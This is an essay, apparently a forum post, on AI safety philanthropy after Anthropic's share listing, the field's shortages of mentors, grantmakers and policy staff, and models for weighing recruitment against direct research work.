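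Much of Ransohoff's forecast depended on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing, and it made the full filing public in October. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

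The promised money comes through three channels. The values below use the price on 23 November. The first two values are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes updated, and the third is based on the founders' share count.

| Channel | Value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has given 5% of its shares | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
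| Employees' pledged shares, with the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their own shares | $118 billion | Up to a year after the listing, with some from about May 2027 |

The total is $262 billion, and hardly any of it is liquid. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that staff other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. They must wait up to 180 days to sell most of the rest. Employees have a strong incentive to pledge shares, since Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give and one for each that newer staff give. But many will give through donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

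The founders' pledge is the largest and the least secure. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable. Its value has also changed a lot, from about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation to $79 billion at the private price Sataua used in October and $112 billion at the listing price. A bad year for AI shares could bring it back down to the February figure.

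The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, which makes it a firmer commitment than a pledge. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, and because the fund is a company rather than a foundation, no law requires it to pay out a minimum each year.

Anthropic has actually given or committed much less, and mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers in nonprofits. The item closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards.

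### How much of it is for AI safety?

In 2026, before the listing, Stein-Perlman guessed that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, most of it from Anthropic. He added that another reasonable person put the figure at about $40 billion, and that the two hadn't argued it out. Even the lower figure would cover current spending of $1 billion a year for forty years without any investment returns.

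Both numbers depend on what a fairly small group of people decide. Some of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which is the main reason to expect a large share to go to AI safety. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge in January as a response to the concentration of wealth, and Anthropic has talked about using its fund to help workers whose jobs AI affects. If 15% of the $262 billion went to AI safety, the total would be about $39 billion. The valuation has risen since Stein-Perlman wrote, so a smaller share than he assumed might now be enough to reach his higher figure.

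He doubts that existing organisations could use that much. He thinks the best unfunded projects are already several times worse than the average funded one, and that doubling the rate of giving would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar again. He expects spending to reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shares become liquid. Some of the remaining money might one day pay for research by AI systems, though he considers this very uncertain.

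If he is even roughly right, funding again far exceeds the people available to use it, by more than in 2021. It is also uncomfortable that, as in 2021, so much depends on the value of one company. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a nonprofit, so part of the established funding could lose value at the same time as the new funding. Anthropic differs from FTX in that its shares trade on a public market and it reported $33 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But a charity that hires on the strength of a pledge still depends on a share price and on donors who can change their minds.

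Donors who have cash today may do the most good by giving it before the rest of the money arrives. Kaufman made this case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* in December 2025, when a prediction market put the most likely date for the listing in mid-2027. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to divide between the two years. Moving the second $100,000 from next year to this year raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. Kaufman especially favours gifts that help organisations prepare to use more money, because in his experience programmes take time to grow. Until spring 2027, those organisations have to pay any new managers or trainers with grants from existing donors.

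## Which kinds of labour are scarce in AI safety now?

AI safety organisations say they can't find enough people, yet they turn away most of those who apply. Both can be true because most applicants are junior and most of the unmet need is for senior people.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation with no time to train anyone hires only people who can already work alone, even if it has money for more salaries. A few larger organisations could have absorbed more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

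Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also stands to benefit from his conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. But the main finding is easier to believe because it is awkward for an organisation that mostly trains junior researchers.

### How many people work in the field?

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed recent count of AI safety staff in September 2025. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time staff each had working on safety. He found about 620 technical staff at 68 active organisations, and 489 people at 45 organisations doing other work, such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

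The technical figure doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. A curve fitted to his data from 2010 onwards gives 21%. The apparent fivefold growth in other work is less reliable. Six organisations founded before 2020 account for 133 of the 489 people, so the 2022 estimate probably left out some existing staff.

The count has errors in both directions. It misses many academics and Chinese groups, and anyone who works on safety at an organisation that doesn't call itself a safety organisation. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, but a researcher there said it had about 18. The count also lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, where someone thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The total of 1,100 is best read as a rough figure for specialist organisations, and the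 whole field is probably larger.

An April 2026 review of the published evidence on hiring found no reliable newer count. If the number of technical staff kept growing at 21%, it would reach about 750 by autumn 2026.

The same review expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Growth of 21% from a staff of 620 would add about 130 jobs, and replacing 5% of existing staff would open another 31. That is one opening for every 12 to 16 people who finish. Even if the field were actually twice as large, there would be one opening for every six to eight.

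The real odds are better than this, because some people complete two fellowships in a year and others find work at universities or companies that the count leaves out. MATS says 80% of its earlier trainees work on AI safety. But the programmes can't all place people at that rate unless the field is much larger, or growing much faster, than the count suggests.

### Junior researchers

MATS has become much more selective since 2022, although it has also grown. The trainee and mentor numbers below come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

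| Summer cohort | Trainees | Mentors | Trainees per mentor | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 5.7% |

Other programmes report similar acceptance rates, typically between 1% and 5%. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that rates have stayed about level for two years because programmes have grown along with interest. Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

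Counts of applicants at each selection stage give a better idea of how many good people a programme loses than its acceptance rate does, since some applicants were never suitable. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these counts for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, an AI screen removed about 200 who clearly fell short, and AI scoring of the rest removed nearly 1,200 more. The remaining 804 could apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them as people they might take. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

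So at least one mentor was interested in each of those 63 people, but MATS had no immediate place for them. It probably also lost good candidates at the earlier stages, because applications are a poor guide to how trainees will do. Application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort (MATS, 2026). Coding test results helped predict who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. These comparisons cover only people who got in, so they understate how well the process separates strong applicants from weak ones. Still, MATS must be rejecting quite a few people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

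Training someone with good technical skills to be a junior safety researcher takes less than a year. A MATS fellowship lasts ten to twelve weeks, and some trainees get an extension of six months or more. The limit on new researchers is the number of supervised places in programmes and in the jobs that follow.

Demand for junior researchers may also fall. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI agents take over more of it. They said experienced engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later.

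### Research leads and mentors

A research lead chooses what a team should work on and notices when a project is failing. Teichman's interviewees called this judgement "research taste" and thought it was perhaps the hardest skill to teach. They also said that three months is often too short to tell whether a trainee can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

People learn this judgement mainly by completing projects. Ethan Perez's successful projects take him three to eight months each, so a newcomer working at his pace could finish between four and twelve in three years. Three years is therefore a reasonable guess at the minimum time to become a mentor, and many people will take longer or never become one.

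Many people are willing to mentor. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS, and 57 mentors took part. MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in 2022. The shortage is of mentors whom MATS rates highly enough, and it could look worse than it is if the selection committee turns down good mentors.

People in the field also disagree about what mentors should teach. Most of the technical organisations in Teichman's interviews wanted researchers who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. He thinks people who can set new agendas may be worth more to the field, and most of these organisations expected to value them more within two years. A critic who hires for Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, says the typical MATS trainee has got worse, and that half of a recent cohort could hardly explain why AI might threaten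 human survival. MATS rejects this and says trainees' technical ability has steadily improved. Mentors' average ratings barely changed over four cohorts, which supports neither side. But mentors who wanted fast experimenters would have rated them highly even if the critic would not hire them.

Research managers can help existing mentors supervise more people, and they don't have to be excellent researchers, so a good manager from another technical field might be ready much sooner than a new mentor. But MATS's managers often come from research backgrounds, and the April 2026 review names research managers as one of the hardest senior roles to fill.

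### Why more applicants change nothing

Suppose a field has 100 mentors and each takes four trainees a year. One trainee in ten becomes a mentor after three years, and nobody leaves. If 8,000 people apply for the 400 places, the field accepts 5% of them and gains 40 mentors three years later. If a recruitment campaign doubles the number of applicants, the field accepts 2.5% of them but still trains 400 people and gains 40 mentors.

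In general, the number of mentors in a given year is

- mentors this year = mentors last year + 4 × 0.1 × mentors three years ago

Growth in this model depends on how many people each mentor trains, what share of them become mentors, and how long that takes, but not on the number of applicants. The modelled field has 140 mentors in year three and 276 in year six. In the long run it grows by about 25% a year, or 22% if 5% of mentors leave each year.

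| Change to the example | Mentors in year six |
|---|---|
| None | 276 |
| Twice as many applicants | 276 |
| Better selection, so that one trainee in eight becomes a mentor | 325 |
| 20 experienced mentors join from outside at the start | 331 |
| Trainees become mentors after two years | 402 |
| Each mentor takes only two trainees | 184 |

More applicants could still help by letting the field select better candidates, as in the third row, but the weak link between MATS's application data and its mentors' ratings suggests that this benefit would be modest. Recruiting 20 experienced people helps slightly more in the example, even though it adds very few applicants.

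The last row matters because MATS now has 1.2 trainees per mentor, far fewer than the four in the example. Mentors often have full-time research jobs and may share trainees, so they might be able to supervise more. MATS says it has also moved to three cohorts a year, and a mentor who took part in all three would supervise between three and four people. But if mentors averaged only 1.2 trainees a year, the number of mentors would grow by only about 10% a year.

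The example is also optimistic because it leaves out the supervision people need in the three years before they become mentors. The same senior researchers usually provide that supervision.

### Founders, managers and operations staff

New organisations could create more supervised jobs, but they need founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which Coefficient Giving published in May 2026 to recruit staff, says dozens of new projects are needed, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. Coefficient Giving had begun to look for founders itself because the applications it received left important gaps.

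The evidence for a general shortage of founders is mostly anecdotal. Several incubators help people start AI safety organisations, and the April 2026 review found none that had reported a lack of promising candidates. Funders usually want a founder who already has a reputation in the field, which people most often earn through research. That takes at least as long as becoming a research lead, and it selects for people who may not be good at running an organisation. A founder also takes on more risk than a researcher, often for little extra pay or status. MATS added a ten-week track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which may help people who already have some standing.

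Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, finance and other support for researchers. Organisations can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but someone who runs a fellowship needs to know it. Advertisements for general roles often attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom are suitable. Organisations then have to choose between young people who understand AI safety and experienced managers who don't.

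A commenter under *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* also distinguishes motivated juniors, who may be plentiful, from people with years of experience in operations, management, communications or policy, who are scarce. This suggests that recruiting experienced people is quicker than training beginners. A manager with ten years' experience might learn enough about AI safety in six months, but a recent graduate who knows the field well still needs years to become an experienced manager.

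Few programmes are set up for such people. Most fellowships select for research ability, and interviews with eight AI safety organisations found that personal connections dominate hiring for general roles. Outsiders have neither a suitable fellowship nor the connections that would help them get hired. One head of operations can allow an organisation to take on several researchers, so the field may be losing more from this gap than one would expect from the number of vacancies.

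### Policy and communications staff

AI safety policy mainly lacks people who understand both AI and government. Teichman's interviewees said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive, or how a rule gets made. People learn much of this by working in government. People in policy roles also need to keep good relations with officials who disagree with them.

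Legal and practical requirements reduce the supply further. Work on American policy often means living in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A researcher in India can apply to a technical nonprofit that hires remotely but not for most jobs in an American agency.

Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy and governance, and together they probably train several hundred people a year. At least a few have left places empty, which suggests that too few applicants met their standards. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 17 of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track received an offer (3.8%), compared with 6.4% for experimental research. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

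A placement of a few months can teach someone how an office works, but the contacts and judgement of a senior policy adviser take years to build. The same is probably true of senior communications staff. Some advocates say the field has plenty of policy ideas but too few people to draft them as laws and campaign for them. One advocate blames grantmakers, who by his count include four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. There is less public evidence on policy hiring than on research hiring, and Teichman's conclusions about policy hiring come from only a few interviews.

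### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects a donor should fund. In March 2026, Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, made a quick estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world were doing this full-time for AI safety. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year. That works out at about $17 million to $33 million each.

One argument that grantmaking depends more on staff than on money is that Coefficient Giving's technical team more than tripled its grants in 2025, when its staff tripled. According to the organisation's May 2026 job advertisement, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient Giving often hires nobody instead. It extended the application deadline because too few people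 had applied.

The money is still there a year later, but the field loses a year of the work it would have funded, and perhaps a founder who takes another job while waiting. Lacking a grantmaker therefore harms the field, though less than losing $30 million would.

A commenter who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that staff were the real constraint. The fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving can't find them if part-time grantmakers can.

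Coefficient Giving gave several possible reasons in its reply. Some organisations want money from other donors so that they don't depend on one source. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. In other cases, Coefficient Giving had made a grant recently and had no time to check whether the organisation needed more, or it hadn't yet reached the application. Only the last two reasons result from a shortage of staff, so the critic is partly right that hiring won't close every funding gap.

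The reply is more convincing about what new staff would do. They would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and people to fill them, which takes much more work per dollar granted than assessing applications. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this.

Grantmakers can sometimes be trained quickly. Coefficient Giving has hired several people straight from university who moved large sums within eighteen months. But it can hire only so many such people before it needs more experienced managers, a limit research organisations also face. Fast growth is possible from a small base. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

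Prizes could distribute money with fewer grantmakers. A funder names a result it wants and pays whoever achieves it, without choosing the winner in advance. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could reach space twice in two weeks, and 26 teams together spent over $100 million trying to win. It is much harder to specify a test that shows an AI system is safe than to check whether a spacecraft has reached space, and experts would have to write the test and judge the entries. Prizes seem more useful for narrow results, such as reproducing a paper's main finding. They also favour teams that can pay their own costs until they win.

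More independent donors would help in another way, because they can support work that a large foundation avoids. A private foundation can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while an individual can pay for both. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal spending on AI safety. But independent donors still have to assess projects, and if they all ask the same few advisers, those advisers become the bottleneck.

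The need for grantmakers will grow if AI companies' owners give as much as people expect. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has since restated Ransohoff's forecast as about $40 billion a year for all causes, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Even 5% of that would be $2 billion a year for AI safety. At $30 million a year per grantmaker, the field would need 67 more grantmakers, which is more than it has now.

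### Moving staff inside AI companies

AI companies can reassign their existing staff, a source of labour that nonprofits lack. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. For comparison, McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025 and 620 in the whole field.

The 150 engineers do not all count as new safety researchers. Reliability work, for example, may mean keeping a service online, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Security is closer to the purpose of AI safety, since it can stop criminals or governments from stealing a powerful model. The field also lacks security skills. The April 2026 review reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security expertise, while very few training programmes teach it.

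AI companies can reassign engineers much faster than the field can train them. Teichman found that the companies rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because they already know the code. A measure that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions or writing software. People outside the companies have little chance to learn to balance these demands, and a three-month fellowship is a poor substitute for years of work on such systems. The companies sometimes hire fellowship graduates for safety research, especially those with a particular skill such as testing language models.

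Reassigning a company's engineers to safety work eases the shortage of engineers inside companies much more than the shortage of mentors, policy staff or grantmakers outside them. The company's managers still decide what the engineers work on and can return them to product work when a product is late. An outside auditor can't borrow them without losing its independence. But a company that moves 150 people in one decision adds as many workers as a training programme would produce in several cohorts, so persuading a company to do it could be worth more than another round of recruitment.

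## When is recruiting others worth more than doing the work oneself?

Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, made the multiplier argument in March 2026. She argued that spending a short time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life probably does more good than spending that time on direct work yourself, because it adds a second career to yours.

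If persuading a friend to work on AI safety takes a month and the friend then does so for thirty years, the field loses one month of work and gains 360. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the friend joined because of you, the expected gain would be 3.6 months.

Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you. Most people have few friends like that, so anyone who recruits full-time soon has to approach strangers, many of whom will be less suitable, harder to persuade or already on their way into the field.

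### The argument as an inequality

We can measure everything in years of the recruiter's own direct work. A year of capacity-building then beats a year of direct work if

*r* × *c* × *q* × *T* > *d*

- *r* is the number of people who enter the field after a year of the recruiter's efforts.
- *c* is the share of them who would not have joined anyway.
- *q* is a recruit's yearly output as a fraction of the recruiter's.
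- *T* is the number of years a recruit works in the field.
- *d* is the direct work the field loses. It is 1 if nobody else would have done any of it, and less if the employer can hire someone nearly as good.

The return on capacity-building is the product of the first two terms. Bergal's first premise is about *d* and *q*, since an outstanding researcher gives up more by recruiting and finds fewer people of equal ability. Her second is about *r*, *c* and *q*. If 5% of recruits leave each year, *T* over the first ten years is about eight years.

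A low opinion of AI safety research in general is not a reason to recruit others instead of doing the research oneself. If most of the research is useless, people who join to do more of it will add just as little.

Recruits also give up other work. A reader of Bergal's essay asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should switch to AI safety. If their old work was as valuable as their new work, recruiting them achieved nothing. Strictly, *q* should therefore be the value of the recruit's work in AI safety minus the value of what they would have done otherwise. The subtraction matters less for a student who would otherwise have gone into banking.

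### A case where recruiting wins

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives BlueDot Impact as an example. BlueDot, which has seven staff, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If its courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

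Suppose BlueDot had seven staff throughout its first five years, which probably overstates the total. That is 35 years of staff time, so *r* is about 29. With *c* at 0.1, the return is 2.9 additional workers per staff-year. If each recruit does eight years of direct work and is half as productive as a BlueDot employee would have been at it, one staff-year produces about eleven years of direct work. Recruiting would still produce more than doing the work directly if the courses had made the difference for only one in a hundred of those people.

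That is a wide margin, but the 10% is an assumption. The figure of 1,000 jobs is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of about 1,100 staff at specialist organisations in 2025. Either 80,000 Hours defines AI safety jobs much more broadly than he does, or the field is much larger than he found. The calculation also leaves out the time mentors and managers later spent training the same people. Bergal commented on a draft of the guide, so the guide isn't independent support for her view.

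### A case where recruiting loses

Suppose an experienced researcher leaves a post that the employer can't fill, so *d* is 1, and spends a year running an introductory course for students. Four of the students win places on training programmes, but two of them would have done so without the course. The other two are each half as productive as the researcher and work for eight years, so together they do the equivalent of eight years of the researcher's direct work.

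But if the programmes were already full, each of the two recruits would take a place from somebody on the waiting list who would have done 90% as well. The gain would then be only a tenth of the eight years, or 0.8 years, which is less than the year the researcher gave up.

AI safety programmes are often full; MATS, for example, has a waiting list. An older essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argues that the field needs more organisations that can offer full-time work. Founding one is also capacity-building, and in the example it would raise the gain from 0.8 years to eight. The researcher's mistake was therefore to recruit students when the field had too few places for them.

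### Cotton-Barratt's model of a growing movement

The inequality counts only the work that recruits do themselves. Recruits may also bring in others by telling friends about the field or making it look more respectable. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents a model that includes these effects.

He places everyone on two scales. Awareness is how much a person knows about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. The movement consists of people who are high on both. Publicity, such as a stunt that makes the news, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

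A movement can end up in four states:

- Saturation: it has enough people to do all the useful work.
- Acceptance: nearly everyone knows about it and agrees, as with taking lead out of consumer products.
- Controversy: nearly everyone knows about it but only some support it, as with abortion.
- Collapse: people turn against it or lose interest.

Under saturation or acceptance, recruiting doesn't change the movement's final size. It only gets the movement there sooner, and the gain is

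benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth comes forward

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people grows by ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra members bring all later growth forward by a day, which is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years of work. Each extra member is therefore worth about 25 years of work. If the movement will only ever reach 20,000, each is worth about 2.5 years.

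We can apply this to AI safety using the earlier figures of 1,100 people and 21% annual growth, or about 230 more people a year. One extra recruit is worth about 17 years of work if the field eventually reaches 5,000 people, but only about four years if it stops at 2,000.

Both results are probably too high. The formula assumes that existing members cause the movement's growth, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a recruit may be worth much less if outside events cause that growth. Much of the recent interest in AI safety surely comes from the AI systems themselves. He also says that persuading people who were about to join anyway should count for as little as a tenth as much, unless somebody reaches new people to take their place.

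The model also shows why movement growth can't always beat direct work. Recruiting is valuable only for the direct work it leads to later, and that benefit shrinks towards zero as the movement approaches its final size. A movement that does too little direct work may also stop growing, because critics have an easy target and newcomers can't tell what the movement is for.

Controversial recruiting can also reduce a movement's final size. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million, and a stunt would bring in 300 people but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The movement would gain a month of growth but end up with 10,000 fewer members. Over the twenty years after the movement stops growing, it would lose more than twice as much direct work as the stunt creates.

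Cotton-Barratt tentatively valued a new member of effective altruism at about $300,000 of direct work, using numbers he said were guesses. He thought the movement was growing by about ten people a day and might reach millions. Todd's later count of 7,400 active members in 2020 suggests two or three new members a day, though they may not have counted the same people. Slower growth makes the largest outcomes less likely, and those outcomes accounted for most of the $300,000.

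In 2017 he added that large movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. He thought the ideal for some problems might be a small community of people very well placed to contribute.

### The meta trap

Effective altruists often call capacity-building "meta" work and direct work "object-level". In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Wildeford (2015) worried that a movement could become very good at expanding but not much good at helping anyone.

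One of his arguments was that every link in a long chain adds a way for the plan to fail. In an example similar to something he had funded himself, a donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, who advise student groups, which recruit students, who later earn money and give it to charity. If there are five links and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole chain works only 17% of the time.

Wildeford also worried that recruits would copy their recruiters. If student groups teach that starting student groups is the best thing to do, their members will start more groups, and nobody will do the work the groups were for. At college he had joked about a "Club Club" whose only purpose was to recruit members for Club Club. He quoted Jeff Kaufman, who doubted that a movement built entirely for growth could later turn into one for helping. Wildeford wasn't against meta work, though, and planned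 to give half his donations to it.

Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, replied that everybody already agreed the movement shouldn't do only meta work, and that the useful question was how much it was doing now. He estimated that less than 5% of the movement's resources went to meta work and guessed that the best share was 10% to 20%. Wildeford's even split would therefore have meant devoting about ten times as much to it. A reader who added up the budgets also got 5%, with $3.2 million for meta work and $62 million for everything else. But Todd's definition of meta was broader than Wildeford's, since it included research into which causes deserve money.

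That reply is weaker for AI safety today. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If AI safety nonprofits spend roughly $1 billion a year, as Stein-Perlman estimates, the team's grants equal about 15% of that spending, which is already within Todd's preferred range. The comparison is crude, because some of the grants go to other risks and other funders also pay for capacity-building. It also covers only money, and nobody seems to have measured the share of labour that goes to capacity-building.

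Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, gave a different reply to the Club Club worry. Shah, who ran a student group and helped to coordinate others, thought that chains of organisations nearly always end in direct work, because an organisation somewhere in the chain would have to change direction drastically to prevent it. If one organisation supports many others, they are also unlikely to all fail.

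But Shah thought the amount of direct work at the end could be much smaller than people expect, for several reasons:

- Exaggeration builds up. If each of five organisations overstates its effect on the next by 20%, the first will overstate its final impact by about 150%.
- Averages mislead. An organisation usually does its best projects first, so an extra dollar or employee adds less than the average one did. BlueDot's eighth employee might produce far fewer than 2.9 recruits a year.
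- Several organisations can claim the same person. Suppose Alice would have done nothing without help from each of five groups. Each spends $1,000 on her, and she does $2,000 of good. Every group can correctly say that it doubled its money, but together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000.

The last problem affects *c* directly. Five programmes could each put *c* at 100% for the same recruit, and each could be right about what would have happened without it. Anyone deciding how much labour the whole field should put into recruiting has to divide the value of that recruit by the combined labour of all five programmes.

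Todd answered that small organisations often become more efficient as they grow, and Shah agreed that this could outweigh the fall in value of each extra dollar. Todd also asked for evidence that the traps were actual problems rather than just possible ones. Five years later, Shah still stood by the list but accepted that the essay had not shown that any of the traps happened in practice.

### How each kind of work helps the other

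Recruiting and research make each other more productive over several years, although they compete for the same hours in a single afternoon.

Good direct work attracts people without any recruiting. Wildeford pointed to GiveWell, which for years concentrated on research and put little effort into outreach, yet won over many donors and a large foundation. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about existential risk in 2015. He thought a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest in the subject, so research that showed how to reduce the risk might be among the best ways to recruit. This is probably less true now, because a student who doubts that AI safety is a real subject can read hundreds of papers.

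Direct work also produces mentors, whose projects give newcomers something to work on. Suppose a programme needs one organiser and the equivalent of two full-time mentors to train twenty people. Adding a second organiser without more mentors won't increase the number trained, and adding two more mentors may increase it only slightly if nobody selects applicants, rents an office or pays stipends. The field should move people into whichever role limits how many people the programme can train.

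Bergal describes a Redwood researcher who joined Harvard's AI safety student group and met Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, at one of its retreats. The researcher then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on. Redwood might not have found him without the student group, which would have had less to offer him without Redwood's research. Bergal chose the story to show capacity-building at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

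How much capacity a direct worker builds depends on how they do the job. According to 80,000 Hours, an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students, but one who cares little about mentoring won't develop much talent.

### Who should switch now?

Bergal thinks many of the marginal hires at larger organisations, including METR, Redwood, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or helping to set the strategy of a leading one. But she says that she has no rigorous method for comparing capacity-building with direct work, and that people could make plausible cases for different answers.

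Her view comes partly from having done both kinds of grantmaking. In 2021 she divided her time between technical research and capacity-building, and she later chose capacity-building because she thought that team was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks opportunities in technical research are significantly better now than they were then, but she still considers capacity-building massively underrated.

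Her claim is easier to believe because it is about marginal hires. If someone turns down a research job and the runner-up does it 80% as well, the field loses only a fifth of a year's work each year, so *d* is 0.2. The gap between the best candidate and the next is often much larger for senior jobs.

Capacity-building jobs can be harder to fill than direct-work jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, an AI policy research group, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most participants in a programme that prepares students to run university AI safety groups have also gone on to research. If these examples are typical, a good organiser is harder to replace than a good junior researcher.

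Bergal asked several people outside capacity-building for their opinions. Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, who both worked on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, agreed with her. Hazell would move a decent number of people out of research and policy. Both are her colleagues, so they probably share many of her sources.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also thinks the field does too little capacity-building. But he puts more weight on getting direct workers to spend a larger fraction of their time on it, because he thinks the two kinds of work complement each other. A researcher who spends half a day a week mentoring gives up about a tenth of their research time and doesn't have to leave their job.

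Shlegeris was more doubtful about switching. He didn't know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could found or shape an organisation, but he thought those who could do so should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He said it was very unclear which had worked better, but that MATS was at the very least competitive. This is a notable concession from the head of a research organisation, although Redwood has benefited from MATS by hiring its trainees.

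### Reasons to do direct work first

*Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* argues that people should try research before they build the field. It accepts that getting two people to join can be better than joining alone, but points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research. It advises capacity-builders to spend six months on a research project of their own, and anyone planning an incubator to start an ordinary organisation first.

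This is partly because research involves knowledge that is hard to get second-hand, such as how it feels when a year's work fails, or how to defend an idea that nobody else understands yet. Someone who has never faced these problems can't give much help to a trainee who does, and doesn't bear the consequences of giving bad advice. The author met people who had finished BlueDot's course expecting to become researchers but found no next step, and a couple of them lost interest in AI safety.

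The other part is that nobody knows which research will make AI safe. A recruiter who sends every student to the same few groups may be spreading the same mistakes. The author cites a theorem by Scott Page, who studies collective intelligence:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity of the guesses

Error here is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. If the right answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 12, their average is right. If both guess 12, each person is still off by 2, but now their average is too.

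The theorem is true of averages, but a field doesn't average its research projects, and a varied set of bad projects may all fail. The practical advice is more convincing. Spending six months on research sacrifices little, since the research is itself direct work, and it may help a capacity-builder choose better recruits and guide them better. It can't be essential, though, because full-time Stanford students started MATS as a side project.

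A commenter on Shah's essay added that direct work may teach a community more. It often gives faster feedback and builds contacts with experts. The commenter asked whether the community would be better off in ten years with people who had spent the decade recruiting, or with a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Another commenter compared recruiting too early to a company hiring lots of staff before deciding what to sell. AI safety has many more research agendas and employers than effective altruism had in 2016, so the comparison fits it less well, but it still applies to anyone recruiting for a research area that has no mentors yet.

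### Who suits which work?

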